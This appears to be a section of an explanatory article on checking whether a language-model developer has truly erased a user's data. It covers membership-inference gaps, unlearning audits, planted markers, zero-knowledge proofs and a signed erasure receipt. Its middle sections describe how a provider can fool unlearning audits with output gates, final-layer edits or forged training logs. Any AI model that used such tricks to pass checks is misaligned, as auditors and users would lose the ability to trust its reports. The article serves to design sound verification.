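Membership inference on a single large language model is hardly better than guessing. A developer can get a clearer result by comparing the model before and after the removal. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, use this score:

gap = average over the words of [log(old probability) − log(new probability)]

If the old model gave each word of Ana's post a probability of 0.99 and the new one gives 0.3, the gap in natural log probability is about 1.2 per word. The gap should be close to zero for posts that nobody asked to remove. If the gap for Ana's post is much larger than for those posts, the developer can show that the removal affected her post in particular.

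Tiwary and colleagues tested whether 11 unlearning methods produced such a gap, hid the removal from outsiders, forgot the requested data and preserved the rest, and found that none did all four. Three methods usually left too small a gap to serve as evidence, so the researchers added training that pushes the gap towards at least 6.

A gap of 6 makes each word about 400 times less probable on average. In the example, the probability would fall from 0.99 to 0.0025, far below the 0.3 that might be expected from a model not trained on the post. Such a low probability could reveal that Ana had asked for her post's removal. Tiwary and colleagues hide this by having the original model draft the answers and rejecting drafts with a large gap. This improved the scores, but it keeps the old weights in use with Ana's post still in them. The method is closer to an output filter than to removal, so a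 large gap is poor evidence that the developer has erased anything.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test the unlearning method instead of one person's removal:

1. The auditor prepares groups of examples and randomly picks half of the groups to include in the training data.
2. The developer trains a model and then uses the unlearning method to remove those groups.
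3. The auditor examines the result and guesses which groups the model had trained on.
4. After many repetitions, the auditor converts the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε, the measure of how much influence the removed data can still have.

An ε of 5 already gives very little protection. On a set of small photographs, the lower bound on ε was 79.5 for gradient ascent followed by further training on the retained data, and 142.5 for a method based on the Newton step. The proof for the Newton-step method covers only models whose loss is bowl-shaped, and this model's loss wasn't. On Shakespeare's plays, the bounds were 0.17 and 4.2 respectively, so a method can fail badly on one task and pass on another.

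Two methods whose proofs did apply had very low bounds. One was the noisy fine-tuning method of Koloskova and colleagues, which two of the three auditors had helped design. Its bound stayed near zero even when the researchers set ε to 100,000, a guarantee so weak that it is practically meaningless. So although a high bound is strong evidence that removal failed, a low bound is only weak evidence that it worked.

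This audit doesn't need Ana's post, because the auditor can use invented text. But testing each of the weaker methods took at least 60 rounds of training and unlearning on small models, and that much retraining would be impractical for a large chatbot.

### Planted markers

People can make their data easier to trace by hiding a marker in it before a company trains on it. Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, designed such a test for services that train a classifier on their users' data. In their experiment with news articles, it works like this:

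1. Each participant secretly chooses four words and a topic. In half of their articles, they put the words in fixed places near the end and change the label to the chosen topic.
2. After training, they check that the model assigns this topic to other articles containing the marker.
3. They ask the company to delete their data.
4. They give the new model 30 marked articles and count how often it still picks the chosen topic.

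The model picked the matching topic 95.6% of the time if it had trained on the participant's data and 26.5% of the time if it hadn't, which is close to the 25% expected by chance with four topics. A participant might accuse the company of keeping the data if at least 17 of the 30 answers match. A company that had removed the data would then be falsely accused less than once in 1,000 tests, and one that had kept it would go undetected about seven times in a trillion.

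Those figures use average success rates, but some people's markers worked less well. Allowing for this, the chance of clearing a company that kept the data was 8.1% for one participant, 1.3% for two who pooled their results and 0.04% for three.

Pooling helps even more if the markers are weak. Suppose that a marker works 60% of the time if the data is still in the model and 25% of the time if it isn't, and that each participant makes ten queries. The table keeps the chance of a false accusation below 1 in 1,000:

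| Participants | Matches needed for an accusation | Chance of missing a company that kept the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 10 | 83% |
| 3 | 16 of 30 | 18% |
| 10 | 40 of 100 | 0.002% |

Pooling the participants' results assumes that the queries are independent and that the company treats all participants alike. If the company deleted nine participants' data but kept the tenth's, pooling would hide the one failure.

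Sommer and colleagues also tried a defence that searches for markers and trains the model to ignore them. On handwritten characters, it lowered the test's success rate from 95.6% to 66.6%, which was still high enough for the test to be reliable. But the test usually needs at least a few dozen examples per person, and the company must not know who is asking. Some people whose data the company had deleted still got many matches, probably because someone else had chosen a similar marker.

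Ana can't use this method because she wrote one post, years ago, without a marker. In future posts, she could include a random string and later check whether a chatbot completes it. She should use a different string on each site, because reusing one would link her accounts.

### Passing the tests without removing the data

In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a dishonest provider could pass verification while keeping what the model had learned from the data. They sorted existing checks into two types and designed a way to get around each.

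*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) describes a simpler trick. The provider leaves an image classifier unchanged and adds a gate that recognises the pictures the provider was supposed to remove. When a tester submits one, the gate returns the kind of answer the model gives for similar pictures it never trained on. Another version, used when a whole category of pictures is supposed to be removed, changes only the model's final layer. On average, these tricks succeeded against tests based on the model's answers about 97% of the time. An ordinary output filter could have a similar effect on Ana's prompts, even if the developer doesn't intend to deceive her.

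Zhou and colleagues instead propose checking the model's internal representations. An auditor runs the removed examples and similar retained ones through the old and new models and compares the results. The test has four measures, including how far each example's representation moved and whether it still has the same neighbours. At least two must change more for the removed examples than for the retained ones. The method rejected over 99% of faked removals, and its overall accuracy was about 95% or higher.

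These experiments covered only image models. The auditor also needs a system that accurately shows the model's internals. Even then, a changed representation doesn't prove removal, because some unlearning methods scramble the representation and the model can still output the text again.

### Why the weights cannot prove removal

A developer could offer a log of its training as evidence. The log contains saved copies of the weights, the batch of examples used at each step and the training settings. An auditor repeats some of the steps and checks that each leads to the next saved copy. If none of the batches contains Ana's post, the developer appears to have trained the model without it.

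*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows how a developer can forge such a log without retraining. The forgery works because each training step averages the effects of all the examples in a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. Suppose Ana's post is in a batch of three examples. Her post would change a weight by 0.5, and the other two would change it by 0.1 and 0, an average of 0.2. Three other examples that would change it by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have the same average. The developer can replace the first batch with the second in the log and leave the weights as they are.

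A real model has far more weights, so the forger can only find an approximate match, by trying many random batches without the post and keeping the closest. But an auditor has to tolerate small differences, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues got the difference down to about 0.000001 with batches of 1,000 examples. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the chance of a successful forgery approaches 100% as the batches get larger.

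The same weights can result from training with or without Ana's post, so an auditor can't prove from the weights, or from a log of them, that the developer removed it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that auditors can check only the procedure. They suggest that a regulator could pay for the checks, since ordinary users couldn't afford to.

Despite this argument, the weights can show that removal failed. A model could in principle learn to recite Ana's post without training on it, but that explanation isn't believable if the model recites the post in most attempts. The developer also may not need to prove how the weights came about in order to meet the EDPB's test. The experiment didn't cover language models, and Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that some ways of checking a log might catch their forgeries.

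*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) accepts that definitions based on retraining are generally impossible to audit, and proposes a statistical condition on the model's outputs instead. An auditor can test this condition, but would still have to confirm that the outputs come directly from the model, not from a gate in front of it.

### Cryptographic proofs of training and unlearning

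A zero-knowledge proof can show, without revealing the data or the weights, that a developer ran a particular training program. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that doesn't reveal a file's contents but no longer matches the file if the developer later changes it.

Proving that the program ran correctly doesn't stop forgery by itself, because the developer can still choose convenient batches. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, address this in a procedure for full retraining:

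1. The developer commits to the training set and the original model.
2. When it receives erasure requests, it marks the records to remove in a hidden list. The proof doesn't reveal which records these are or how many.
3. It retrains the model on the other records. A random process that outsiders can verify picks the batches.
4. It commits to the new model and proves that this training produced it.
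5. It also checks whether any remaining example would affect training in almost the same way as a removed one.

The last step would matter for Ana, because it could flag the copy without her name if the developer had missed it.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a system that proves a record is no longer in the committed dataset. But the proof would miss a copy with one changed character, because that would count as a different record. Such proofs also can't show that the developer has no other copy of the data or the old model.

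The biggest obstacle is cost. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compare the following systems:

| What the proof covers | Model | Weights | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Simple classifier | 1,000 | 10 minutes, after an hour of preparation |
| Training with differential privacy | Simple classifier | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| One training step | Image model | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes |
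| One training step | Image model | 10.1 million | 15 minutes |
| The score of a finished model on one passage | Language models | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |

In this comparison, the largest model with proofs of ordinary training steps has about 10 million weights. At 15 minutes per step, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. A language model with 7 billion weights is about 700 times as large. Secure hardware could attest to the training instead, but *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) points out that most such hardware has too little protected memory for large models.

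Proofs may become practical for fine-tuning first. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents a way to prove a common type of fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the rest of the language model fixed. This could help people whose chats a company used for fine-tuning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) says that if the company later removes someone's data, it has to update or withdraw the earlier proofs.

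The last row of the table is different because Liang and colleagues' method checks the model itself, not how the developer trained it. The developer first commits to the weights. An auditor then chooses a passage, and the developer proves what probability the committed model assigns to it. If the auditor chose Ana's post, the developer couldn't use a filter to hide a bad result or switch to another model. For a model with 13 billion weights, the proof would take about 131 seconds, and the auditor could check it in less than half a second. Committing to the weights would take roughly another half hour, but only once per model.

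These times are totals for the main operations, which the researchers measured separately on artificial inputs. The proof also uses a rounded copy of the weights, so its result may differ slightly from that of the chatbot's model. The proof covers only the post's exact wording. Still, this is probably the most promising cryptographic method for Ana, because it addresses what the model can reveal and already works for fairly large models.

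### The personal data each check needs

Keeping Ana's post to test future models would defeat the erasure, and so would keeping old weights that can reproduce it or a training log that contains it.

| Check | Is Ana's post needed? | What else must someone keep or share? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's own prompts | Yes, but she already has it | Chat records, unless she deletes them |
| Comparing the old and new models | Yes | The old weights and some retained data |
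| Auditing the unlearning method | No | Test data, which can be invented |
| Planted markers | No, only the marker | The participant's record of the marker |
| Repeating a training log | Yes, if the log covers the original training | Saved weights and other people's data |
| Proof of retraining | Only to find the copies | The retain set, which stays with the developer |
| Proof of a model's score | Yes, the auditor sends it to the developer | The committed weights |

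The developer should therefore run any test that needs the old model as soon as the new one is ready, record the result, and then delete the post and the old weights. If the developer later compresses or fine-tunes the new model, Ana can supply the post again for another test, or software can load it from the forum for a few minutes. The software can compare the model's answers with the post and save only the number of matches.

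Sending the post to everyone with a copy of the model, so that they can prove they removed its data, would spread the post further. *ZK-APEX* (2025), which concerns models that people have personalised on their own devices, rejects a similar approach as infeasible.

A regulator could check a developer without using any real person's data. It could publish posts about 59 invented people, wait until the developer had trained on them, request their erasure and inspect the results. If the developer handled all 59 correctly, the regulator could be 95% confident that it mishandles fewer than 5% of similar requests. The test works only if the developer can't tell the invented people from real ones.

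### A receipt for Ana

Since Ana can't verify most of this herself, the developer should give her a statement that she or a regulator can check later. It needs to cover what the developer did, to which versions, what remains and when that will go. For example:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | No. 48213, received 2 March, about three web addresses |
| Training set | Passages deleted on 9 March; backups expire by 30 June |
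| Version 3.1, now in use | Still contains the post; a filter has blocked it since 9 March |
| Test of version 3.1 | 41 matches in 3,000 answers without the filter, none in 3,000 with it |
| Version 3.2 | Developer will train it without the post and release it by 1 September |
| Old weights | Developer will delete version 3.1 by 1 October |
| Data kept | Five fingerprints to keep the post out of future training, and a log entry for two years |
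| Not tested | Translations, rewordings and other companies' copies |

The receipt doesn't need to include Ana's name, the text of her post or any mention of her illness. It should cover only the web addresses she supplied. The developer can leave those addresses out of its own log, because Ana has them and can give them to a regulator if there is a dispute.

The developer should sign the receipt digitally so that neither side can change it unnoticed. The signature proves what the developer promised, but not that it kept the promise. That is much easier to check when the receipt is precise than when it only says "we have removed your data". A regulator can ask to see the training files for version 3.2, and Ana can try the first line of her post again in September. If version 3.1 is still in use after 1 October, she can send the receipt to the regulator with her complaint.
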